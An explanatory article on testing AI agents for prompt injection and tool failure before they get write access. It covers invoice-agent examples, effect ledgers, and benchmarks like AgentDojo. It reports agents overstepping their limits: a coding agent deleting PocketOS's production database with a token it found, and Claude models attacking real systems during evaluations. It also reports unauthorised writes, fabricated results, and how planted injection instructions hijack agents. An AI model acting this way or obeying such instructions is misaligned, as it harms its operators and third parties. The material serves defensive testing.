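# Testing AI agents for prompt injection and tool failure before granting write access

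## Why agents are tested before they may write

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write and deploy code, and manage cloud servers. A user can check the answers of an agent that can only read before acting on them, but an agent that can also send mail, move money or delete records may act on a wrong answer before anyone has seen it.

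A write is any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, an email or a new database row. Before granting permission to write, an organisation can run the agent against simulated services, feed it hostile content, make its tools fail and record what it does. These tests check for wrong writes caused by instructions an attacker has planted in the material the agent reads, and by tools that fail partway or don't clearly report whether they succeeded.

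### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. When a user makes a request, the software around the model, called the harness, puts it in a prompt with the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the prompt as text, and passes the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies instead of calling a tool.

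OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, between the user's request and the agent's reply. That could be enough to reach the limit on how much text the model can handle at once. A person who approves the request at the start therefore approves very little of what the agent does next. A misleading result that enters the prompt at the third call can still influence the thirtieth.

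The developer's rules, the user's request, a supplier's email and a database error all reach the model as one stream of text. Harnesses label the parts, and developers train models to respect the labels, but the labels are also text that the model must interpret. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, states that current language models do not enforce any security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

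Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this weakness to one in the old telephone network, which carried control signals and voices on the same channel, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. AT&T later redesigned the network to give control signals their own channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker enters commands in a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the centre's advice that defenders may never fully remove the vulnerability and should concentrate on reducing its impact. For an agent with write access, that means limiting what it can do once an attacker has deceived it, and finding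 out how much it can do requires testing.

### The invoice agent and two wrong payments

Consider an invented example, an accounts assistant called the invoice agent. It has five tools, of which three can write.

| Tool | What changes outside the agent | If the call was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Look up supplier | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Create payment | Money leaves the company's account | The recipient may send it back |
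| Update ledger | An entry in the accounts changes | Staff can restore the old entry if the ledger keeps it |
| Send mail | A message reaches someone outside | A correction can follow, but the message stays read |

On an ordinary day, an employee asks the agent to pay the invoices that are due. The agent reads the mailbox, finds an invoice for £4,200, looks up the supplier's bank details, creates the payment, marks the invoice as paid and emails the supplier a confirmation. The change that a write makes in an external system is called its side effect, even when that change is the purpose of the call, as when the payment call moves £4,200 out of the account.

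Now suppose that an attacker sends an email in the supplier's name. It contains a passage, perhaps hidden from human readers, directing the software that processes the message to pay a different bank account. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, £4,200 goes to the attacker, even though every tool has worked as designed. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* distinguishes it from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the chat. The distinction matters for testing because the invoice agent's user is honest, so checking what users type would not catch the attack. A forged notice of new bank details would deceive some human clerks too, but a planted instruction does not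 have to look plausible to a person.

A wrong payment can also happen without an attacker. The agent requests the payment, the bank's system moves the money, and the confirmation gets lost on the way back. After thirty seconds the harness stops waiting and adds a timeout message to the prompt. This is an ambiguous outcome, a response that does not show whether the write took effect. The natural reaction is to retry, or send the same request again, and the supplier is then paid twice, £8,400 in total. Some harnesses retry by themselves, in which case the model may never learn that there was a first attempt. Giving up is not safe either, because if the agent reports that the payment failed, the employee may well pay the invoice again by hand.

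A retry can do harm unless the operation is idempotent, meaning that performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent because a second mark changes nothing. Creating a payment is not idempotent unless the payment service can detect a repeated request, for instance by an identifier that both requests carry.

The payment may also go through while the ledger update fails. Engineers call this a partial failure, meaning that only some of the work took effect or only some of the data arrived. The accounts still show an open invoice, and the agent will find it the next time it runs and may pay it again. The repair is either to complete the missing step or to make a compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier completed one, such as asking the supplier to refund a duplicate payment. A compensation does not erase the earlier action. Even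 if the refund succeeds, the bank statement shows two payments and a refund, and the company has gone without its money for some days. The refund may also fail.

### Which writes can be taken back

A write is reversible if the system can restore the earlier state, as when a ledger keeps the old value of every entry. It is compensable if the system cannot restore that state but a further action can offset the effect, as a refund offsets a charge. If neither is possible, the write is irreversible. For example, an email that discloses one supplier's prices to another becomes irreversible once someone reads it.

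Whether an action is reversible, compensable or irreversible depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. A duplicate payment to a genuine supplier is compensable, because the supplier will usually return the money to protect the business relationship. The same call for the same amount becomes irreversible in practice once an attacker has emptied the receiving account. A test that only counts wrong payments would score the two alike. An action's class can also change over time. Many storage services use soft deletion, which hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, so the deletion can be reversed until that period ends.

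### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent made a deletion at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and customer records. For more than a day, the deletion appeared irreversible to everyone involved. PocketOS kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting platform. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. No attacker was involved, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the event to 24 April and classes it as unintentional.

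Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it met a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's programming interface (API) that deleted a storage volume holding the live database, along with the volume's backups. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds.

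Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes the answer, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified the guess. Crane called this a confession and put it at the centre of his account. It is weaker evidence than a confession because the model generated the explanation afterwards, when asked what had gone wrong, and the explanation is not a log of what produced the earlier call. One part can be checked. The agent cited a standing rule against running destructive commands without an explicit request, and Crane confirmed that the wording was consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. But the rule, as the agent quoted it, concerned commands in git, the version-control program, and was apparently not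 written with cloud storage in mind.

The two companies largely agree about the infrastructure. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account, the widest scope available. Railway's web dashboard delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours and let the user cancel it, but the API that the agent called deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it. Crane had complained that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that a token could be limited to a single environment of a single project, but conceded that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious.

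Later evidence indicates that PocketOS recovered its data, although some reports say it did not. Crane wrote his post before any recovery, when he had only a three-month-old backup to restore from, and some coverage relied on that early account. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* described the loss of those three months of data as permanent, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover them. But Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab stated that the customer was running again with all its data. Railway has an interest in that version, but Crane, who had publicly attacked the company and contacted lawyers, confirmed the recovery himself. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

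The deletion caused harm even though the data was recovered. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at over 30 hours. On the Saturday, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. His first attempt at repair, restoring the old backup, left newer clients without accounts in the database while the payment system went on billing them. Only Railway could reverse the deletion, using backups that Crane did not know about, so an agent's tester would have been right to class it as irreversible.

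### What a test result can change

A failed test is useful if it leads someone to change the permission, the tool, the harness or the model.

Changing the permission is often the simplest fix. If the token had been limited to PocketOS's staging environment, the same request would have returned an error. A tester who sees the invoice agent send payments to planted bank details might restrict the payment tool to accounts that a human has already approved, or let the agent prepare payments but not send them.

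Railway changed the tool so that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab added that backup deletions would also wait. If an agent made the same wrong guess today, the owner could restore the volume. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a payment service that holds new payments for an hour or recognises repeated ones.

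The harness can ask a person before allowing a write. Crane argued for confirmations that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as a text message to the owner. He also pointed out that Cursor's documentation already advertised guardrails against destructive calls. The agent had sent its request from a general-purpose command line. A harness that checks for a tool named "delete volume" may miss the same deletion when the agent types it as a command, so a tester has to try both.

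The remaining possible changes are to the model and its instructions. Crane expected to be told that he should have used a better model, and replied that he was already running what he considered the best one on sale, with explicit safety rules. One incident doesn't show how often that model makes such a mistake. A different model might make it less often, and repeated trials can measure the difference. Only the other three changes can limit the damage when the mistake does occur, which is why Techzine and Crane both insist that rules in a prompt cannot replace enforcement.

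Tests can also miss the route an agent takes. Crane reports that Cooper's first response was that the deletion should have been impossible and that Railway had "evals for this", meaning evaluations of agent behaviour. Abdelwahab describes a suite of such evaluations for Railway's own assistant, which works through a specific set of tools. The agent at PocketOS, another company's product, bypassed those tools and used an old API endpoint with a token it had found on the disk. Abdelwahab recommends that outside agents connect through a Railway service with predefined tools, but overstates the protection in claiming that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Both of the invoice agent's wrong payments go through "create payment", a predefined tool that it has full permission to use.

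## The test environment and the record of effects

To check whether the invoice agent pays a supplier twice, the tester needs a test environment separate from the company's real bank account. The agent's payments there should change records that the tester can inspect, without spending any real money. The environment must resemble production closely enough for the results to apply there, and it must start from the same state every time so that the tester can compare runs.

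### The parts of the environment

The invoice agent's tools call a mailbox, a supplier register, a bank and a ledger, and the test environment has to supply all four. Before each run, it loads them with seeded state, a fixed set of starting records, for example twelve emails, six suppliers with their bank details, one open invoice for £4,200 and an opening bank balance. After the run, it discards everything so that the next run starts from the same records. Without this reset, an invoice that the agent paid in one trial would be missing from the next.

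The agent should reach these services through the same tool interface as in production, with the same tool names, descriptions, inputs and error messages. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling tools. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) used MCP to run the same six simulated services, together called LIMBO, under one minimal harness and three production harnesses. The interface also includes a service's quirks, such as delays. In LIMBO, an email the agent has just sent takes 120 seconds to appear in a search of sent mail. A test mailbox that updated immediately would make the agent's checks easier than they are in production.

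Delays like this would slow testing if they ran in real time. A virtual clock avoids that by moving simulated time forward whenever the agent waits or a call times out. A payment can then take effect two simulated hours after the agent requests it, at the same point in every trial, and the tester waits only a few seconds.

The tester also needs to insert hostile content and faults. Hostile content goes into the seeded data, for example as an email in the mailbox. Inserting faults requires software that detects a chosen tool call and interferes with it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, identify the call by the tool's name and, where needed, part of its input, so the fault occurs at the same place whichever model is running.

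A grader then decides whether the run passed. The agent must not be able to read or change the grader or its records, because an agent that can see the expected result can reproduce it without doing the task.

### Why faults belong at the service boundary

The service boundary is the point where a tool call leaves the harness and reaches the service. There, the tester can let the bank make the payment and drop its reply, or drop the request before the bank receives it. Both cases produce the same timeout. LIMBO keeps the two messages identical to the last byte, so the agent can find out whether the payment went through only by checking. Writing in the prompt that the payment tool has just timed out would be less work, but no bank would have made or missed a payment, so nobody could tell whether a retry would have been a duplicate.

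A fault written into the prompt also bypasses the harness and any automatic retries it makes. It alerts the model too, since a prompt about a broken payment tool makes the failure the subject of the conversation. Planted instructions should arrive in an email that the mail tool returns, because pasting them into the user's request would test direct prompt injection instead.

Faults at the service boundary may never fire. In 118 of the 2,100 runs where Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. One of their faults, which returns only part of the data, fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row. They kept all these runs in their totals. A tester should log whether each fault fired and whether it altered anything, because an agent that never encountered the fault has not shown that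 it can recover.

### Three ways to build the services

Fully simulated services, such as LIMBO's, are programs written for the test, and they give the tester the most control. The tester can make the same payment succeed in one run and vanish in the next, reset the environment in a moment, and record every effect. But these services do only what their author thought of. If the real bank shortens long payment references and the author didn't know, the test cannot show how the agent handles a shortened reference. Kaynar and colleagues object to simulations that replace files with simple lookup tables, return stock error messages and accept writes that change nothing. LIMBO's writes do change its state, but its billing service imitates the published conventions of Stripe, a payments company, and does not run Stripe's software.

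RetryRealistic, the environment that Kaynar and colleagues built, uses real components where one computer can host them. Each run gets a new directory with real file permissions, databases in SQLite (a small database program), a local web server with prepared responses and a command line limited to 24 commands. The agent has eight tools for 30 tasks. When it tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system returns the error. But only three of the nine fault types come from real components. For the other six, software between the agent and the tool imitates the component's error, such as SQLite's message that a database is locked.

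A real file system and command line matter most after the fault, when the agent can look for another copy of the data or compute the answer another way. Every task has at least one such alternative. RetryRealistic is deliberately less repeatable, because timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on a retry only half the time. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran each condition with three random seeds. The approach is also limited to what a tester can run locally, so the invoice agent's ledger could be a real database, but its bank would still have to be simulated.

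*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) places software between the developer's own agent and its real tools, and runs a task up to three times. In the clean run, the software passes every call to the real tool and stores the response, along with the tool's name, the inputs and the call's position. In the faulted run, it answers matching calls with the stored responses but alters one of them. If the agent reacts with a call that isn't in the store, that call goes to the live tool. For the third run, the developer adds a possible fix, such as automatic retries, and AgentCheck applies the same fault again. If the checks that failed now pass, the fix has worked for that fault in that scenario.

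AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The types cover calls that fail openly, defective data that arrives without an error, and hostile content. Mazumder and Lia tested five combinations of model and harness in their preprint. The best, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 scenarios, and the weakest, which used Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. All five did worst on defective data, where even the DeepSeek agent passed 29 of 40. One scenario replaced India's current population with the figure from the 2011 census. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five agents reported the old figure as current. Automatic retries raised the Llama agent's score on timeouts from three out of ten to ten out of ten, but did not change its score on outdated data.

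Replaying stored responses makes the tools repeatable, but the model's output can still vary. Mazumder and Lia re-ran 36 scenarios with the same stored responses and got identical results. However, their published counts for the Llama agent without any fix total 77 in the comparison of agents and 72 in the experiment on fixes, although both used the setting that minimises randomness in the model's output. An improvement of a few scenarios after a fix could therefore be due to chance.

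Recording also works better for tools that read data than for tools that write it. The clean run makes real calls, so Mazumder and Lia intend live use for servers that are read-only or sandboxed (run in an isolated computing environment). Suppose the invoice agent pays £4,200 through a sandboxed bank in the clean run. In the faulted run, AgentCheck replaces the stored confirmation with a timeout, but the bank receives no request. If the agent retries, the retry is a new call that reaches the bank. The bank will count it as the second payment, or as the first if someone reset the bank between the runs. A test for duplicate payments therefore needs services that execute and count every write.

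### What the grader reads

Suppose the invoice agent pays £4,200 twice after a lost confirmation, then notices the duplicate and gets the supplier to refund one payment. At the end of the run, the account is down by £4,200 and the ledger shows the invoice as paid. A grader that compares only the final state with the expected state passes the run, although the company was missing an extra £4,200 until the refund arrived.

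Final-state grading is popular because it accepts any route to the right result. But it can miss repeated effects, even ones that are never undone, if the comparison does not cover them. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites an earlier study, Rubicon, which found that the scorer of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, accepts a duplicated refund.

The tool-call trace lists the agent's calls with their inputs and responses, so it preserves more of the history. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) recommends grading the entire trace together with timestamps and audit records, because the harmful step may come after several harmless calls or be in a single input. However, if a payment call times out, the trace does not show whether the payment happened.

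The tester needs an effect ledger, which is the environment's own record of every side effect. Each service adds an entry when a write takes effect, whatever response it then sends, and the agent cannot see the entries. Li's grader uses two counts for each effect that the task requires: x is the number of times the effect happened during the run, including any that the agent later undid, and ℓ is the number still in place at the end. The task succeeds if every ℓ reaches the required number and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. Exactly-once success also requires that no x exceeds the required number. In the refund example, the required number is 1, x is 2 and ℓ is 1, so the task succeeds but the run fails the exactly-once test.

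| What happened | Final state | Tool-call trace | Effect ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank pays but its reply gets lost; agent retries; supplier refunds one payment | As expected | Two payment calls, the first timed out; then a refund request | Two payments, one refund |
| Request gets lost before reaching the bank; agent retries | As expected | Two payment calls, the first timed out | One payment |
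| Bank executes a single request twice | £4,200 too little in the account | One payment call, reported as successful | Two payments |

The first two traces are identical up to the retry. The grader has to wait for any pending requests to finish before it reads the ledger, or it will miss a late payment.

Attack tests can use the same principle. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's intended effect took place. A completed payment counts even if the agent crashes afterward, but a payment call that the bank rejects does not. Runs that end in an error stay in the total. Logging the rejected calls separately is still useful, because they show that the model followed the attacker's instruction and something else stopped the payment.

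If a service has no effect ledger, a tester can compare snapshots of its database. Trofimov and Novikov did this for 200 recorded episodes in which an agent's code had failed after at least one attempted write. Their first snapshots skipped large tables, so every shopping cart appeared unchanged. They found such defects by running cases with known changes. They also tried a simple rule that searches the trace for repeated writes after a failure. It found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, because agents also deleted unrelated data and ordered the wrong products, which is harmful even without a repeated write.

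### Writes that the user did not authorise

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark for extra writes of this kind. Its 201 office tasks are ordinary requests, with no attacker, in simulated email, calendar and ticket systems, where a ticket is a record of a customer's problem or an internal fault. For example, a user might ask the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket.

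Each task has an authorisation set, a list of the writes that the request permits. It specifies which object and fields the agent may change and whether it may message anyone outside. After a run, the grader, which uses no language model, extracts the successful writes from the trace and replays them on the starting state to check whether the agent reached the goal. It separately flags every write outside the authorisation set.

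Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agent made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2% of them. In 45 of the tasks the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, and the agent should ask before it does anything. Agents wrote without asking in 38.8% of runs on these tasks, although they had been instructed to ask. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal contained an unauthorised write (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%). Across all tasks, the share of goal-reaching runs with an unauthorised write was 12.8%, but this overstates how often agents make such a write while completing a task, because the ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions and the grader automatically counts their goal as reached.

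Models that completed about the same share of tasks could differ widely in how often they made unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Such writes were about twice as common where records depended on one another or were spread over several tools. The invoice agent works under those conditions, since each invoice appears in the mailbox, the ledger and the bank.

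What a request authorises is partly a matter of opinion. Three human annotators checked a sample of writes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, agreeing with the grader on 72. They reached no clear majority on some others. A more lenient policy, which counts only writes visible outside the organisation, halves the overall rate to 7.6%.

SABench can also show a safeguard's benefits and drawbacks. In a smaller experiment with 115 tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% for three models, but lowered the share of goals reached by 13 to 17 percentage points. Grading only the goals would have shown this drop but not the reduction in unauthorised writes.

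The method is weaker on duplicates because it compares sets of distinct writes, so an exact repeat of a permitted write can pass unnoticed. A test of the invoice agent would need an authorisation set to catch unauthorised writes and the ledger's counts to catch duplicate payments.

### Language models as judges

An effect ledger cannot show whether the agent told the employee the truth about a failed payment. To assess what an agent wrote, testers often use a second language model as a judge, which reads the record of the run and assigns a label.

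Kaynar and colleagues tested how far two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would agree on 216 runs. At first the judges sorted the runs into categories of behaviour, such as getting stuck in retries, drifting from the goal or fabrication, which means asserting a specific result that the agent did not obtain. They chose the same category in 67% of runs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

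kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges' kappa was 0.58, which implies that they would have agreed by chance in about 21% of runs.

Kaynar and colleagues then made the question easier by giving the judges the correct answer to each task and asking whether the agent's final answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure. On the same runs, agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.91. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer categories, and so fewer borderline cases. Agreement also doesn't prove that the judges are right, since two models from the same company could make the same mistake. Still, the result supports using environments with known answers, where the judge can check the agent's answer against the correct one.

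Mazumder and Lia compared their judge with two people on 224 labelled examples. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappa values from 0.69 to 0.87. Yet across the full test, the judge labelled 55% of the DeepSeek agent's runs as having treated faulty or malicious data as correct, while the agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios under fixed rules. Mazumder and Lia treat the judge's figure as an upper limit and use the rules for the verdict, though they warn that the rules can also err because they match set patterns.

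Records can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes errors in HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents. Some of its traces mixed the agent's actions with those from the task's reference solution. Anyone who graded these traces without correcting them would have credited the agent with steps it never took. HAL's maintainers reproduced the errors and added warnings in October 2026, but the archived traces were still unchanged a month later.

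Before testing an agent, it makes sense to test the grader with short scripts whose results are known. For the invoice agent, one script could pay the invoice once, another could pay it twice and obtain a refund, and a third could do nothing and report success. If the grader does not distinguish between them, its grades for the agent are unreliable.

### When a test reaches real systems

A mistake in the test environment can let the agent act on outside systems, which is worse than spoiling a score. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that this had happened in its cybersecurity evaluations. It had begun searching its records after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 runs, the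 search found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they try to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their prompt stated that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose environment the exercises used, had noticed.

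The fictional company in one exercise had the same name as a real website. When the model could not reach its simulated target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the system was real and stopped.

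Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth incident. It happened in January, but the first search missed it and it went undetected until August. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to exit before it looked for another way to finish. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already complained that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months.

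Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had written that they thought their targets were part of a simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless. It still held that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

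These models had instructions to attack and ran without the usual safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how an accounts assistant would behave. But the same set-up mistakes could happen in any test.

### Checks before the first run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the follow-up of 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to block internet access by default, allow only a connection to the model's own API, and verify this before every evaluation. For the invoice agent, a script inside the environment could try to reach a public website, an outside mail server and the real bank. The test should start only if every attempt fails. The script has to run on every machine the agent can use, because the open connection in the July cases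 was on machines inside the exercise.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing such limits in the operating system, because a harness can inspect a tool call but cannot control a program the call has started. NVIDIA also advises restricting DNS lookups, since an attacker can use them to send data out.

A person or an automated monitor should also watch the run and be able to stop it. Anthropic wants this monitoring to cover the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. Monitoring the reasoning alone would be unreliable. When Anthropic tried new reasoning monitors on the old incidents, they missed the PyPI case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. For the invoice agent, a rule that stops the run at any unexpected outside connection would work even if the model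 took the environment to be simulated.

The tester should search separately for working credentials in every file, setting and seeded email, because the agent at PocketOS found its token in an unrelated file. Anthropic tells evaluators to keep the API keys outside the environment, and NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets without ever showing them to the agent. Credentials for the simulated bank should not work at the real bank, which the tester can confirm from outside the sandbox.

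It is safer to fill test accounts with invented suppliers than with a copy of the company's mailbox. A copy would make the test more realistic, but it would also contain real suppliers' addresses and bank details, and a test email could reach one of them if the network check had missed something. Testers should check that no real business or website has the same name as an invented supplier, and use email domains reserved for testing, such as example.com.

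The prompt should state the limits of the test as instructions. Anthropic now recommends telling a model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, as Anthropic's earlier prompts did. Blocking the internet is not a full solution either, because some tests need it. In its follow-up, Anthropic mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which a Claude model that had deliberately been given internet access took unauthorised actions online.

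Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable, since agents often look for a way around an impossible one. Some fault tests are impossible by design, such as one where a bank outage never ends and the payment cannot go through. The invoice agent then needs a permitted way to stop, such as a tool for reporting that it could not pay, and the grader must accept that report as correct.

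## Test cases with planted instructions

A test for indirect prompt injection gives the agent a legitimate request and puts an attacker's text in the material it has to read. An employee might ask the invoice agent to pay the invoices due, while one supplier's email contains a line telling the agent to send £900 to an unfamiliar account. The tester must check whether the agent paid the genuine invoices and whether the £900 left the account.

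### The parts of a case

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern that many later tests follow. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each case combines a legitimate user task, such as paying a bill saved in a file, with an attacker goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark inserts text requesting the attacker's goal into a placeholder in the simulated data, for example in an email or on a web page. After the run, one short program checks whether the agent completed the user task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

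A test case is useful only if the agent encounters the planted text. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore stored the tool calls that solve each user task, and they plant text only in what those calls return. Their checks use ordinary code to inspect the environment. They chose not to use a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Since user tasks and attacker goals are separate, every task can meet every goal in the same environment. An earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, had combined them in the same way, but it handed the model a single tool result and did not let it work through the task. AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals give 629 cases, here in the order workspace, Slack, travel and bank:

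(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

Automatic pairing can produce unfair cases. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a bill-payment task in which the planted text replaces the contents of the bill. The agent cannot tell whom to pay or how much, so it fails the user task even if it ignores the attacker. A test of the invoice agent should put the planted text next to the invoice details and keep those details readable.

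### Three rates

AgentDojo reports three rates. The second and third are calculated over attack cases, each a single run of one user task paired with one attacker goal.

benign utility = user tasks solved with no attack present / user tasks run with no attack present

utility under attack = attack cases in which the agent solves the user task and causes none of the attacker's effects / attack cases run

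attack success rate = attack cases in which the attacker's goal is reached / attack cases run

The last two percentages need not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Claude 3 Opus did neither in about 36% of cases. This is weak evidence of the attack's effect, because the same model failed a third of the tasks when there was no attack.

The table shows four of the ten models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, with an imaginary agent that refuses every request.

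| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| Agent that refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On attack success rate alone, the refusing agent ranks best and Command-R+ second. But Command-R+ solved only a quarter of the tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They gave as a likely reason that models which struggle with ordinary tasks also struggle to carry out an attacker's instructions.

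Safeguards can have the same effect. *CT0* (2026) tested a guard that inspects an agent's proposed writes, using 32 AgentDojo tasks with two attacks each. The guard cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but when there was no attack, the agent completed only 13 of the 32 tasks, down from 23. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded against an agent with AgentDojo's default instructions, but its traces showed that it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. An accounts assistant that behaved this way might be safe to deploy, but it would leave many payments for someone else to make.

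The attack success rate also doesn't measure whether the user would find out about the attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the rate into overt successes, which the user could notice in the agent's final answer, and covert successes, which leave no sign there.

### What the fixed attack showed in 2024

All the figures in the table come from one attack, a message that addresses the model and the user by name and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. Three other wordings from the same period succeeded in only 4% to 6% of cases on GPT-4o. Choosing the best of the four attacks for each case brought the rate to about 58%. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacks as well as the agent, and a low rate may only mean that the tester chose weak attacks.

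When the message addressed GPT-4o by another model's name, the attack's success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7%. A tester who reuses an attack on a different model without changing the name could mistake this drop for better resistance.

Results also varied widely by environment and goal. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, possibly because the attacker controlled a large part of what the tools returned there. One travel goal never succeeded because it required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did one of the two, which counted as a failure. A write test should check each harmful effect separately, because the hotel booking alone would cost the user money.

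### The government extensions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, extended AgentDojo while working with the UK AI Security Institute. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI fixed bugs in the existing cases and added more dangerous goals. These include downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending out the user's files in bulk, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user is due to meet. CAISI could often get the agent to carry out all three types of goal.

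NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the public code from this work, connects AgentDojo to Inspect, the UK institute's software for running evaluations. The version in the UK collection, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, adds workspace tasks that use a command line and lets testers switch off all the planted text to measure benign utility. The main benchmark has also grown, to 949 cases in Lee and colleagues' tests, mostly because the workspace tasks are now paired with 14 attacker goals instead of six.

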